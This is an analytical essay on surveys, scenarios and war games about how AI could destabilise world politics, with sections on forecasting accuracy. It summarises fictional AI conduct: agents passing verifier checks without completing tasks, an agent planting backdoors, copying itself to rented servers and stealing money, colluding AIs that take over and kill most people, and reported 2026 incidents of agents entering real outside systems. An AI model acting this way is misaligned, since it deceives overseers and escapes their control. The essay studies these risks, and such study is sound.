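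| | Coherent rules | Fragmented rules |
|---|---|---|
| Concentrated AI | Regulated Bipolarity | Contested Hegemony |
| Diffused AI | Inclusive Governance | Fragmented Multipolarity |

Comparing the two futures in the right-hand column would show whether respondents feared concentrated or diffuse AI more when states had not agreed on common rules. This comparison matters most because more than 80% of them expected governance to be fragmented. It would also be a better test than the 2022 survey, which asked about diffusion and governance separately. Brandt and Segal do not discuss the ranking in either article. If CFR published the ranking with each respondent's forecast, readers could see whether the people who expect concentration also fear it. CFR would have to ask them separately whether they blame scaling for concentration.

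## Scenario exercises and simulation games

CFR asked its respondents to rank four complete futures. People who write scenarios or play simulation games have to work towards such a future step by step, deciding at each step who knows what and how the others react. They may have to decide, for example, what China would do in the month after it discovered a secret American AI project, a question no survey covered. The drawback of both methods is that someone has to make up the answers.

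### Five futures from nine yes-or-no questions

*Advanced AI* (2025) follows five scenarios from 2025 into the late 2020s or early 2030s and gives each two endings. Özcan, Juijn and colleagues wrote it for the Centre for Future Generations (CFG), a Brussels think tank that advises policymakers.

The team started with 25 factors that could change major decisions about AI and kept nine that seemed fairly independent of one another. These included whether AI can make AI research at least three times as fast, whether anyone publishes the weights of a model that took more than 10^27 operations to train, and whether the United States and China both launch huge rival projects. Treating each factor as a yes-or-no question gives 512 combinations. Like Kilian and colleagues, the team used morphological analysis to narrow these down, but they relied on their own judgement instead of survey ratings.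 They discarded combinations that seemed inconsistent, implausible or irrelevant to policy.

Twenty experts from universities, civil society and government commented on drafts of the scenarios. The Centre for Future Generations left out people with direct ties to industry and chose not to assign likelihoods. The scenarios therefore reflect what the think tank and its reviewers considered plausible and useful to discuss.

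None of the nine questions asks whether AGI will need a new paradigm. All five scenarios extend today's deep learning, and they differ in how far it gets and in what people do with it:

| Scenario | How far AI gets | First ending | Second ending |
|---|---|---|---|
| The Plateau | Data run short and extra compute brings little | *A Bright Winter*: AI shares crash, then cheap AI spreads gradually | *Decentralised Mayhem*: criminals exploit freely available agents |
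| Big AI | Agents do weeks of work but still need supervision | *The Agent Economy*: fast growth, rising unemployment, very rich companies | *Silicon Blackmail*: three companies can block regulation |
| Diplomacy | Models help to train their successors and learn to deceive | *Licensed Utopia*: a treaty lets a few licensed firms continue | *Unstable Pause*: the great powers slip back into competition |
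| Arms Race | Governments pursue automated research in secret | *Hot War*: China and the United States fight over Taiwan | *Multipolar World*: a nuclear standoff ends in a fragile truce |
| Take-off | AI runs nearly all AI research | *The Cognitive Revolution*: abundance, with people barely in charge | *Loss of Control*: AI systems seize power |

Only one of the ten endings is a war between great powers, and only one is an outright AI takeover. Concentrated power is much more common, and it doesn't require AGI. In *Big AI*, access to compute largely determines who can build strong systems, as people who fear scaling expect. By mid-2027, three American companies hold about 85% of the market for advanced AI. In *Silicon Blackmail*, the companies threaten to withdraw their services when the European Union tries to tighten its data rules, and the EU gives way. American states later face the same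 threat. The AI works as intended and elections continue, but governments no longer dare to pass laws that the companies oppose.

*Big AI* also separates the danger to democracy from the danger of war between states, which arguments against scaling often combine. In its scenario, capability is highly concentrated, yet China avoids an all-out race because the agents are not decisive in war. If this is realistic, concentration can damage democracy without making war much more likely.

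### Whether a plateau would be calmer

*The Plateau* describes a scenario that seems reassuring to anyone who fears scaling. By late 2026, companies have used up the best internet text, and artificial data are a poor substitute. Developers train agents with verifiers, programs that check whether a task has been done, but the agents learn to pass the checks without completing the tasks. Defence analysts conclude that AI will not give either side a decisive military advantage, and talk of an arms race fades. Actual AI progress had not levelled off by December 2026, but a plateau could still come later.

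The story splits into two endings when the leading company, FrontierAI, gambles on a training run that uses a new mixture of training methods and five times more compute than any earlier public model. In *A Bright Winter* the run disappoints. AI shares fall and many start-ups close, but people have time to adapt and the largest organisations can defend themselves against cybercrime.

In *Decentralised Mayhem* the run succeeds. Rivals hire away FrontierAI's researchers and learn its methods, and four months later another company publishes the weights of a comparable model. The model has built-in protection against harmful retraining, but a research collective breaks this by December 2027. Criminals then use the unrestricted agents against shops, transport networks and local governments. The disorder begins when the plateau ends and the new capability spreads. Governments respond by banning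 the publication of models trained with more than 10^26 operations. As training became more efficient, a growing number of capable models would fall below that limit.

Neither ending includes a war or an AI takeover, partly because CFG's selection rules make both unlikely in a plateau. The team rejected any arms race without automated AI research, reasoning that AI would probably not become a top national-security priority without the rapid gains such research would bring. They also rejected futures with neither automated research nor a reliable way to align very capable AI, because weaker systems would pose less danger. Of the 512 combinations, 256 have no automated research, and the two rules leave 64 of those.

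The rule about arms races is questionable. A state can start a race because it expects its rival to make rapid gains, even if those gains never come. Before FrontierAI's last training run, nobody in the story knows whether scaling has reached its limit, so a nervous government might well act as if it had not. The commitment problem can also lead to war over an expected shift in power that would never have happened. *The Plateau* makes a good case that weaker AI would offer fewer routes to catastrophe, but it is less convincing about war because it assumes that governments would recognise the plateau in time.

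### Similar technology, war or treaty

Comparing *Diplomacy* with *Arms Race* shows how much politics could matter. In both, CFG assumes that the largest training run initially grows 3.25-fold a year, and AI helps to automate research.

In *Diplomacy*, an agent called Nova plants hidden entry points in FrontierAI's systems while helping to improve the company's security. After FrontierAI releases Nova, a user tells it to make fast profits. Nova finds one of the entry points, copies itself to rented servers and steals about $140,000, mostly through scams. The damage is small, but the public is frightened and governments agree to jointly fund safety research. After another company warns that it can no longer make its newest model safe to release, the United States and China restrict the release of stronger systems.

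In *Arms Race*, both governments take control of AI development before any such incident. The United States starts a secret project, and China steals the weights of several American models with an insider's help. An American cyberattack then delays China's project by a month. In July 2028, China's president, who has seen projections that the United States could have superhuman AI before 2029, proposes a pause in military AI. The United States refuses because it would have no way to check whether China was complying.

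In *Hot War*, Chinese troops land on Taiwan a month later. Both sides have largely automated their command systems, so retaliation begins within seconds. China eventually strikes American data centres that are helping to run the war, and the United States warns that it will treat any further attack on them as a nuclear first strike. In *Multipolar World*, China blockades Taiwan and threatens nuclear action, and the two governments back down. Neutral countries then send auditors to data centres and chip factories under an inspection scheme that had seemed impossible before the crisis, though both sides still suspect hidden sites.

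These scenarios suggest that reliable inspection could matter more than whether AI advances through scaling. But CFG made the lack of inspection a starting assumption of *Arms Race*, so the failed pause is not independent evidence that such talks would fail. In the first draft, the rivalry also led to open conflict. The team added the more restrained ending after feedback, so the even split between war and truce does not indicate how likely each outcome is.

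### The crisis in *AI 2027*

The best-known scenario of this kind is *AI 2027*, which Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, and four co-authors published in April 2025. They ran about 25 tabletop exercises while preparing it. In the scenario, a fictional American company, OpenBrain, builds enormous data centres and trains agents mainly to do AI research. China steals the weights of one of OpenBrain's models in early 2027, but has much less compute to run it on.

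AI 2027 describes a fictional company, OpenBrain, that by March 2027 is running 200,000 copies of a superhuman programmer and improving its algorithms four times as fast as it would with human researchers alone. By September, a stronger successor makes about a year of algorithmic progress every week. Researchers then find signs that this system is working against them. A whistleblower tells the press, and a committee of executives and officials has to decide whether to slow down, knowing that China is about two months behind.

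AI 2027 has two endings, which depend on whether OpenBrain, a fictional US company, continues racing China to build more powerful AI or slows down. If it continues, its AI and the Chinese counterpart agree on a false peace that serves both AIs, and in 2030 they kill nearly everyone with biological weapons. If it slows down, OpenBrain goes back to models whose reasoning people can read and solves the alignment problem, and the US and China eventually make a real deal. Even in this ending, a small committee controls the strongest AI in the world.

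The crisis depends on several assumptions:

- automated research speeds up enormously within months
- training produces hidden goals that people notice late
- China is close enough behind to make a delay frightening
- neither government can trust a promise to stop

After an initial stage of scaling, the automated researchers invent a form of memory that lets a model think in long strings of numbers instead of words, and a more efficient way of learning from hard tasks. The system that threatens its makers builds on these methods. It could count as a hybrid in the 2022 survey's terms, or perhaps as a new paradigm if the changes were large enough. *Unstable Pause*, by Özcan and colleagues, includes a similar development, in which new designs stop expressing their reasoning in readable text and researchers lose much of their ability to inspect them.

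The two projects are not independent. Kokotajlo and his co-author Eli Lifland were among the 20 experts who advised CFG, and CFG used *AI 2027*'s estimates of available compute as an upper bound for its own. Both projects describe stolen weights, secret projects and tension over Taiwan, but because of these links, their agreement is weak evidence that events would take this course.

#### What critics dispute

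In June 2025 a blogger who writes as titotal criticised the mathematics behind the dates. In one version of the forecast, AI can handle longer and longer software tasks, and each doubling of the task length takes 10% less time than the last. If the first doubling takes 4.5 months, infinitely many doublings take only

4.5 / (1 − 0.9) = 45 months.

The curve therefore shoots up within four years, even if AI can do only very short tasks at the start. Chan and colleagues' 17-month calculation has the same weakness. The criticism undermines the precision of the dates more than the idea that progress could accelerate.

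Vitalik Buterin, who co-founded the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, objected to the ending a month later. He argued that the scenario lets the leading AI become almost all-powerful while everyone else's defences hardly improve. If AI can design a virus that kills nearly everyone by 2030, he reasoned, other people should by then also have far better ways to detect infections, clean the air and make vaccines, as well as better protection against hacking. If he is right, a lead of a few months may not be decisive, which would make the race less dangerous.

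The AI Futures Project had always said that events could move more slowly than in its scenario, AI 2027. At the end of 2025 it published a new model that put the full automation of programming about three years later than its earlier model had, mainly because it now expected less help from AI before that point. The delay matters a great deal for planning, but it does not by itself make the later steps less dangerous, since companies and states could face the same choice in 2030 with even more chips.

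### What players do in a race

Avin wrote in his survey of methods that the field lacked realistic and engaging role-play games about AI's future. This led him and others to develop Intelligence Rising, which began as a free-form exercise in 2018 and became a tabletop game with firmer rules a year later. Teams represent the United States, China and AI developers such as Alphabet, Microsoft and Baidu, and all of them try to develop radically transformative AI. They choose policies and invest in research to gain stronger capabilities, and facilitators decide the results of their moves.

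Drawing on 43 games over four years, the facilitators later reported that races were destabilising and that good outcomes nearly always depended on coordination between players who had strong reasons to compete. Players did reach international agreements, but these were often fragile. Cyberattacks and unexpected crises could change the course of a game, and companies' interests often clashed with those of their governments.

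Katzke and Futerman use the game as evidence that a race to superintelligence could lead to war. They report that states falling behind regularly attack the leader. The facilitators say this happens because, without a treaty protecting other states' independence, a state outside the leader's alliance could see the new AI as a threat to its existence.

Saying that players "regularly" attacked does not give a rate, though, and even an exact count would only show how often they attacked in a game whose rules set them all competing for the same prize. If players have read that a trailing state should strike first, they may be acting out that theory, and citing the game as support for it is then partly circular. The games are better evidence about cooperation. They show that players often struggle to sustain agreement even when they are in the same room and nobody will die if it fails.

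*Exploring AI Futures Through Role Play* (2019), which Avin wrote with Ross Gruetzemacher and James Fox, makes more modest claims for the first version of the game. The three hoped role-play would reveal important decision points and research gaps, and educate the players. None of these aims requires the game to produce realistic frequencies.

One player's account of two tabletop exercises from the AI Futures Project, the group behind *AI 2027*, shows how much the roles matter. In one exercise, a worried and unusually competent American government led an international agreement to pause AI for as long as possible, and the humans won easily. In the other, China was worried and competent, but the American government and the companies behaved roughly as the players expected them to in reality, and the AIs won easily. The player pointed out that China had much less leverage than the United States.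 Two games prove little, but changing one assumption at a time at least lets players see its effect.

### Games for governments

RAND, an American research organisation that often works for the US government, runs exercises that begin with a crisis. In one, *Two Moonshots*, a facilitator plays the National Security Advisor and leads participants through a response (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025, *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Two Moonshots Scenario*). In another, players act as the most senior committee of the National Security Council and respond to a cyberattack by rogue AI agents. *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Robot Insurgency Scenario* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) reports on four runs of this exercise.

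In a third exercise, on misuse and accidents in biology, an AI-generated virus escapes by accident and causes a pandemic. Shenk, Chessen and colleagues ran it ten times with 119 participants, including senior government officials, and described it in *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Viral Uplift Scenario* (2026). Canada's government also held a full-day exercise in the spring of 2025 with the Centre for International Governance Innovation (CIGI), a Canadian think tank, for participants from government, universities and business. CIGI's *AI National Security Scenarios* came out of that exercise.

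Repeated runs help separate one group's quirks from reactions that many officials share, but ten runs are still few. Even if all ten groups chose the same response, as many as a quarter of similar groups might choose differently. The RAND exercises start after the crisis has begun, so they can test whether a government is ready for rogue agents or an engineered virus, but not whether scaling makes either more likely. Because the players all advise Washington, the organisers have to decide how China, the companies and the AI behave.

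### Why a detailed story convinces

A story can make a future seem more probable by adding reasons for it. In *Extensional Versus Intuitive Reasoning* (1983), the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman described an experiment with professional forecasters. One group estimated the chance that the United States and the Soviet Union would break off diplomatic relations in 1983. Another group estimated the chance that the Soviet Union would invade Poland and that relations would then break off. The second group's typical estimate was about three times as high, although both events together can't be more likely than the break alone. The invasion gave a reason for the break, which made it easier to imagine.

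*AI 2027* and CFG's scenarios contain dozens of such links. If a story has ten essential steps and each has an 80% chance of following from the one before, the whole sequence has a chance of

0.8^10 ≈ 11%.

A reader who finds every step of a scenario believable may conclude that the ending is likely, even though all the steps together are improbable. The same is true of happy endings, including *Licensed Utopia*, which needs a technical breakthrough, a treaty and a first year of inspections that goes well enough for governments to allow stronger models. But other routes could lead to the same outcome, so the low probability of one detailed war story does not make war unlikely.

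Avin warns that popular fiction can fix people's attention on extreme or misleading futures because authors need to entertain. Policy scenarios are more careful but must also attract readers. CFG openly preferred futures that would matter to policymakers. Misuse was more relevant to policy and CFG had to limit the number of stories, so it left out a future in which powerful open models spread without large-scale misuse, even though that future was not unlikely.

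People who use these methods reply that they are not trying to forecast. Avin thinks the methods are meant to widen the range of futures people consider, reduce surprises and provide a common language. He would judge a collection of stories by what it leaves out rather than by whether each story comes true. Girven, who works on RAND's exercises, describes them as a way to bring structured feedback into a policy area that is still mostly speculative.

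*Unstable Pause* partly supports this reply. The United States and China ban the release of their strongest models so that terrorists cannot misuse them, but companies keep developing stronger ones internally. Outside safety researchers then have only older models to study, which may be too weak to deceive, so safety research falls behind. Experts who rated "misuse" and "loss of control" separately would probably have missed that a measure against one could make the other worse. Researchers can examine that link without believing the rest of the story, for example by testing whether methods that detect deception in older models still work on newer ones.

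Scenario writers and game designers could test how different technical paths affect stability. The same teams could play one game in which AGI requires the largest data centres and another in which an algorithm achieves it with little computing power, with the same arrival date and secrecy rules in both. They might find, for example, that in the second game neither side has a reason to bomb data centres, but each suspects the other of hiding a breakthrough.

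## How expert judgements have held up

Surveys, interviews and games all draw on what people believe about AI, and by late 2026 events had tested some of those beliefs. Events can show whether AI reached a certain score by a forecast date, but they can't test the harm ratings in the 2022 survey in the same way. It is only possible to ask whether experts were right about things that did happen, and whether a good record on those is a reason to trust their views on harm.

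### The 2022 tournament

Between June and October 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute, a group that studies how people make predictions, held its Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament. The 169 participants were either specialists in subjects such as AI, nuclear weapons and pandemics, or "superforecasters", generalists with a record of unusually accurate predictions. They answered 172 questions, from the price of hydrogen to the chance of human extinction. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* gives scores for the 38 questions with known outcomes. On four AI milestones, both groups had thought the actual result unlikely:

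| What AI achieved | Probability from specialists | Probability from superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Its score on MATH (competition problems) | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| Its score on MMLU (academic multiple-choice questions) | 25% | 7.2% |
| Its score on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad, in July 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |

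For the Olympiad result, the specialists' forecast received a squared-error penalty of about 0.84 and the superforecasters' 0.95, whereas a forecast of 50% would have received 0.25. The four outcomes in the table are far from independent, since anyone who expected language models to improve slowly would have missed all of them. The table therefore shows something closer to one large error than four. If the outcomes were independent, the chance of all four would have been about 1 in 500 on the specialists' figures and 1 in 32,000 on the superforecasters'.

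The same forecasters, by contrast, overestimated progress in climate technology. Specialists expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $3.50 a kilogram in 2024 and superforecasters expected $4.50, but it cost $7.50. Across all 38 questions, the two groups were almost equally accurate. Individual participants beat educated members of the public but did not beat two simple rules, one predicting no change and the other continuing the current trend. Many questions concerned rare events or slow-moving quantities, which favoured these rules. The median of the participants' forecasts was much more accurate than a typical individual's.

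The institute also found correlations close to zero between forecasters' accuracy and their views on long-run risk. Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) report in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* that the specialists were more pessimistic than the superforecasters, especially about AI, and that four months of discussion hardly changed either group's views.

The specialists worried more about AI than the other group did, and they also gave a higher average probability to the progress that occurred, 24.6% against 9.7%. This is only weak evidence in favour of the pessimists, because it compares two groups on what was largely one trend. The 38 questions, few of them about AI, are also a weak measure of skill, so a real link between accuracy and risk estimates could have gone unnoticed. So far, the scores don't show whose estimates of catastrophe to believe.

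### Monthly forecasts from 339 experts

In June 2025 the institute began asking a fixed group of people for forecasts every month. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) describes a group of 339 experts, including highly cited AI scientists, economists, technical staff of leading AI companies and policy specialists. Superforecasters and members of the public answer the same questions. Participants give a range as well as a best guess on many questions, which lets the organisers separate disagreement between experts from each expert's own uncertainty. These two sources each account for about half of the total variation. The different kinds of expert gave very similar forecasts.

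Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared some of the forecasts with events. He sits on the panel himself. The table combines his figures with the institute's:

| Question | Forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Score on FrontierMath, whose problems might take a doctoral student days | Median expert: 75% by 2030 | 94% by September 2026 |
| AI solves a Millennium Prize Problem or substantially helps to | Median expert: 60% chance by 2040 | Apparently solved in September 2026 |
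| Longest software task AI completes 80% of the time | Median expert: 3.4 hours by the end of 2026 | 3.1 hours by May 2026 |
| Combined yearly revenue rate of OpenAI and Anthropic | Superforecasters: $90 billion by the end of 2026 | $100 billion by July 2026 |
| Share of work tasks done with AI | Most forecasters: 4% by the end of 2025 | 5.7% |

The 60% Millennium Prize forecast is not bad by the usual measure, since its Brier score is only 0.16 if the event happens, where 0 is perfect. But it has only one deadline, 2040, so it does not show how soon the experts expected a solution. In a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 AI researchers, the median date for AI to solve a problem of this kind was about 2054. Todd had given it a 7% chance by the end of 2027.

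Forecasts about the wider economy were more accurate. Todd, like most forecasters, expected no large effect on output or employment by now, and he finds none. Experts have therefore underestimated AI's capabilities more than its effects on society, and judgements about stability depend on both.

The panel's view of AI's long-run impact changed only a little between summer 2025 and spring 2026, before most of these outcomes were known. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* compares answers from 264 experts and superforecasters who rated AI's likely impact by 2040 both times. The scale has ten levels, with electricity at level 8. The experts' average rose from 7.86 to 8.06 and the superforecasters' from 7.50 to 7.89. The biggest surprises in mathematics came after the 2026 ratings, so the small change does not show that experts ignore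 new evidence.

### What did the panel's 23% mean?

Even the panel's organisers misreported the question behind one of its most quoted results. Respondents read three descriptions of AI at the end of 2030. In the slow scenario, AI can do half of the freelance programming jobs that take a person about eight hours, but it rarely finds new solutions to difficult problems. In the rapid scenario, it writes prizewinning novels, compresses years of research into weeks and develops cures for cancer by itself. The report at first gave the average expert's view as a 23% chance of the rapid scenario and a 28% chance of the slow one.

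But the question had asked what percentage of panellists would, in 2030, choose each scenario as the best match. A forecast of how people will vote is not a probability that something will happen. Suppose one expert sees a 10% chance of rapid progress. She expects 80% of the panel to choose "rapid" if it happens and 17% to choose it even if it does not. Her average forecast of the vote is

0.10 × 80% + 0.90 × 17% ≈ 23%.

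Another expert sees a 30% chance and trusts the panel more, expecting 70% to choose "rapid" if it happens and 3% otherwise:

0.30 × 70% + 0.70 × 3% ≈ 23%.

Their answers agree, although one thinks rapid progress three times as likely as the other does.

*A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute's "Longitudinal Expert AI Panel"*, a forum post from November 2025, raised this objection, and the institute corrected the report. One participating forecaster admitted he had misread the question too. One of the report's authors, speaking for himself, defended the design, arguing that researchers can score a prediction of the vote, while people may still disagree in 2030 about which scenario came true. That is a good reason to ask about the vote, but the organisers could also have asked for the experts' own probabilities.

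Another objection in the post was that the slow scenario came close to AGI and respondents had no slower option, which could have raised their expectations. The report's author replied that respondents were choosing the best match, so those who expected less could still choose "slow", and that some panellists thought the slow scenario had already arrived. Forecasters disagreed about the future partly because they disagreed about what AI could already do. Within a year, AI had overtaken part of the slow scenario, in which it would seldom solve open mathematical problems even in 2030. By October 2026 it had solved hundreds of them.

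### One in 20 or one in 15 million

Wording can have a far larger effect when people estimate very unlikely events. The forum post cites a survey by the institute in which changing the format changed the estimated chance of human extinction by 2100 by a factor of 750,000. The figure comes from the full report on the 2022 tournament, which the institute released in 2023 with *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"*. The respondents were members of the public in a separate survey of 912 college graduates, not specialists or superforecasters.

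When these graduates gave a percentage, their median for extinction was 5%. In a follow-up survey of people from the same sample, the researchers asked them to fill in the X in "1 in X", after showing them ten examples of known probabilities. The examples included a coin landing tails (1 in 2), death by lightning (1 in 300,000) and a newborn baby becoming US president (1 in 10 million). The median was now 1 in 15 million, and

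0.05 × 15,000,000 = 750,000.

For extinction caused by AI, the median fell from 2% to 1 in 30 million, a factor of 600,000.

Neither figure is a reliable measure of what people believed. People asked for a percentage tend to give whole numbers between 1 and 99, so someone who thinks an event is possible but very unlikely may write 1 or 2. The list of examples pushes answers lower, and 1 in 15 million is close to the chance it gave for the future president. The follow-up changed the format and added the examples at the same time, so its results don't separate the effects of the two changes.

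The institute's staff replied in a personal capacity. One wrote that the team had thought a lot about framing but was surprised by the size of this effect. He expected a smaller effect in the tournament itself, because specialists had already formed views and superforecasters are used to working with probabilities. The author who defended the panel agreed that wording always matters, but argued that the critic had confused a difficulty in measuring tiny probabilities with the effect of wording in general. He said the panel was running its own tests.

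These replies are reasonable, but they don't show how large the effect is among specialists. In the tournament, specialists put the chance of extinction from AI by 2100 at 3%. If the odds format lowered their answers by a factor of only 1,000, their estimate would be about 1 in 33,000. The surveys in which AI researchers gave a median 5% chance of an extremely bad outcome also asked for percentages.

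The 2022 survey's ranking of the three paradigms may be more reliable than any of these numbers. Respondents chose between verbal answers and saw the paradigms side by side, so a format that made everything look worse would have raised all three ratings. The ranking would change only if the format affected one paradigm more than the others.

### Dates that moved

The 2022 survey's respondents gave their highest likelihood rating to AGI in 20 to 40 years (2042 to 2062), so it is too early to test their judgement. Other groups' estimates have shifted but mostly stayed within this window. In the AI Impacts surveys, Grace and colleagues asked AI researchers when machines would have an even chance of outperforming people at every task. The estimate moved from 2060 in the 2022 round to 2047 in the 2023 round, after moving by only one year in the previous six. ChatGPT was released between the 2022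 and 2023 rounds.

The researchers revised their forecast for the distant goal by 13 years in about 15 months, while their predictions for the 32 tasks that appeared in both rounds became only one year earlier on average. They had seen progress on the tasks, but their view of the distant goal also seems to have shifted with the general mood.

The wording of the questions affected these dates more than a year of progress did. The 2023 date was 69 years later, at 2116, when the questionnaire asked about automating all occupations instead of all tasks, although the two events are nearly the same. Respondents who named the year in which human-level AI would become 50% likely gave a combined answer 17 years away, while the answers of those who gave probabilities for fixed years put the same point 34 years away. AI Impacts' *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* recommends combining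 the answers on tasks and occupations and showing how widely individual experts differ. That would represent expert opinion more faithfully, but it would not show which wording had produced the better forecast.

Results also depend on where researchers look for experts. Gruetzemacher, Paradice and Lee (2019), in *Forecasting Transformative AI*, surveyed people at three AI conferences in 2018. Attendees of the conference devoted to human-level AI gave earlier dates, with less uncertainty, than the others. The median respondent expected AI to be capable of 40% of paid human tasks within five years. That deadline passed in 2023, but nobody can say which respondents were right, because there is no agreed way to count the tasks.

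Software tasks are easier to measure. METR times skilled people on tasks, then finds the task length at which an AI system has a 50% success rate. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure* (November 2026) reports that this length has been doubling about every 3.6 months. The length was about an hour in March 2025, and public models now reach up to 27 hours on a new, harder set of tasks.

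The panel had asked about the stricter standard of 80% success. Between 20 April and 11 May 2026, the median expert gave 2030 as the date by which AI would be as likely as not to have managed eight-hour tasks at that standard. Superforecasters said 2028. But METR measured an 80% horizon of 3.1 hours on 8 May, and at one doubling every 3.6 months this would reach eight hours in

3.6 × log₂(8 / 3.1) ≈ 5 months.

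The 80% horizon may grow at a different rate from the 50% horizon, but each doubling would have to take more than two years for the experts' date to be right.

Neither measurement gives a date for AGI, because METR's tasks mostly involve software and have answers that a computer can check. In the same survey, the experts gave an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that AGI exists. Assuming that happens, their median date was 2050. Their definition required AI to outperform nine in ten professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation. An expert can accept METR's results and still think that much of this work will take decades to automate. However, Todd finds that events have so far moved at 70–90% of the pace in *AI 2027*.

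The 2022 respondents gave a new paradigm a mild rating, but some of them may have pictured one that was decades away. If automated research found one soon, that rating might also need revising.

### Failures that have already happened

Safety failures in 2026 provided a different kind of evidence. Chan and colleagues describe OpenAI agents that entered real outside systems during tests, and other companies' agents did the same. In *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (September 2026), Anthropic disclosed four cases involving its Claude models. It judged the behaviour misaligned because the models had discounted evidence that their surroundings were real and had pursued their tasks recklessly, but it found no attempt at concealment in those cases. Meta and Google also confirmed incidents.

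In August, OpenAI announced a two-week pause in some of its reinforcement learning. According to its *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026), it also stopped training and evaluating its most capable models from 20 September to 1 October, after a research model gained limited internet access. It now trains its frontier models without live internet access and requires a review before a model moves from research to use by staff.

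All these systems came from companies that are scaling up deep learning, so the failures count against any claim that today's methods are safe because they are familiar. The failures also make some of the 2022 respondents' worries look less speculative, although pursuing an assigned task recklessly is different from seeking influence.

The incidents can't show that another path would be safer. A fair comparison would need equally capable systems built by a different method and given similar tasks and access, and none exist. Mistakes in how people set up the tests also partly caused the incidents, and a company in a hurry could make the same mistakes with a brain-like agent. Someone who thinks scaling is the safest available path would have expected such incidents about as much as someone who thinks it is the most dangerous, because both expect capable agents to misbehave sometimes. The incidents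 therefore give neither of them much reason to change their mind about which path is safer.

Supporters of scaling could even cite the incidents in its favour. Small failures in weaker models gave companies the chance to stop, investigate and change their procedures, as DeepMind's strategy of gradual improvement assumes they will. In the sudden breakthrough that Byrnes fears, there might be no weaker models to learn from. But this argument depends on companies learning enough from each failure before they build the next model, and too few months have passed since the pauses to judge whether they do.

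### What a better survey would ask

A better survey would have separate questions on method, speed and diffusion. Experts would first assign probabilities adding up to 100% across the three paradigms. For each paradigm, they would then estimate how fast takeoff would be and how many actors would have the technology. They would estimate harm last, using an event that people could later verify, such as a war between nuclear powers within ten years of AGI.

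The harm questions should come in pairs that differ in one respect. For example, an expert might first suppose that AGI arrives in 2035 through scaling, with two companies in control of it, and then suppose the same date and the same two companies but a new method. The difference between her answers is her estimate of what the method itself contributes. Suppose her estimates of the chance of war are these:

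| | Few actors hold AGI | Many actors hold AGI |
|---|---|---|
| Scaling | 12% | 6% |
| New paradigm | 15% | 9% |

Whatever the diffusion, she thinks the new paradigm is three points worse. But suppose she also expects scaling to leave AGI in few hands with a probability of 90%, against 10% for the new paradigm. Her overall estimate of the chance of war is then

0.9 × 12% + 0.1 × 6% = 11.4%

for scaling, and

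0.1 × 15% + 0.9 × 9% = 9.6%

for the new paradigm. In a survey like Kilian's she would rate scaling as more destabilising, even though she thinks it the safer method in any given political situation. A government that read only the overall figures might discourage scaling. Her full answers would suggest that it should prevent concentration instead.

No expert could answer questions about all 108 trajectories, so the organisers could give each one six or eight pairs at random and combine the results. If the differences between paired answers had a standard deviation of ten percentage points, 100 experts answering a given pair would be enough to estimate the average difference to within about two points. Half of the experts could give percentages and the other half odds, which would show how strongly the format affects specialists' answers.

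Conditional questions of this kind are already in use, though not for comparing methods. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Automating Catastrophic Risk Forecasts* (2026) describes a system in which four leading AI models estimate the risk of a catastrophe that kills at least a tenth of humanity. On 10 September, their median estimate of the chance that AI would cause such a catastrophe by the end of 2030 was 0.47%. When each model assumed that AI capabilities six months later would be at the upper quartile of its own forecast, its estimate typically rose by a factor of 1.42. Researchers could use the same system to ask conditional questions about a new paradigm. AI models can answer questions about thousands of combinations without fatigue, and one had matched superforecasters on the institute's benchmark by July.

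It is too early to rely on such answers, whether they come from people or AI. Alexander (2026) explains in *The AI Forecasting Agenda* that success on ordinary questions may not carry over to conditional ones, such as how an election result would affect the chance of a stock-market crash. One difficulty is that the supposed condition makes other conditions more likely. If capabilities rise unusually fast, companies have probably also invested more and raced harder, so the factor of 1.42 may include the effect of the race. Paired questions reduce this problem only if they state which circumstances stay the same.

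Calibration checks would add questions that bear on the same argument but can be resolved early. The organisers could ask how much it will cost in two years to match today's best model, how many companies will be within six months of the frontier, and whether the United States and China will have agreed on any inspections. An expert who thinks scaling is dangerous because it concentrates power should be good at predicting concentration. A low score would weaken her argument at a point that others could check, though the tournament gives reason not to treat a high score as proof that she is right about war. The organisers could also question the same people again, as the monthly panel does. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) says that the panel's repeated questions may help to distinguish real changes of mind from noise.

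Finally, the organisers should publish the experts' reasoning, with names removed, next to their numbers. The monthly panel has collected 1.7 million words of explanation. If the 2022 survey had collected even a sentence from each respondent, readers might know whether people feared scaling itself or only AGI that came early. Summaries are a poor substitute for the reasoning itself. In *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench*, Good Judgment, the company behind the superforecasters, complains that the institute's blog post about one round of the panel gave a very different account from the full report. Good Judgment has an interest in the matter because it sells human forecasts, but readers can check its complaint because the institute published the report.
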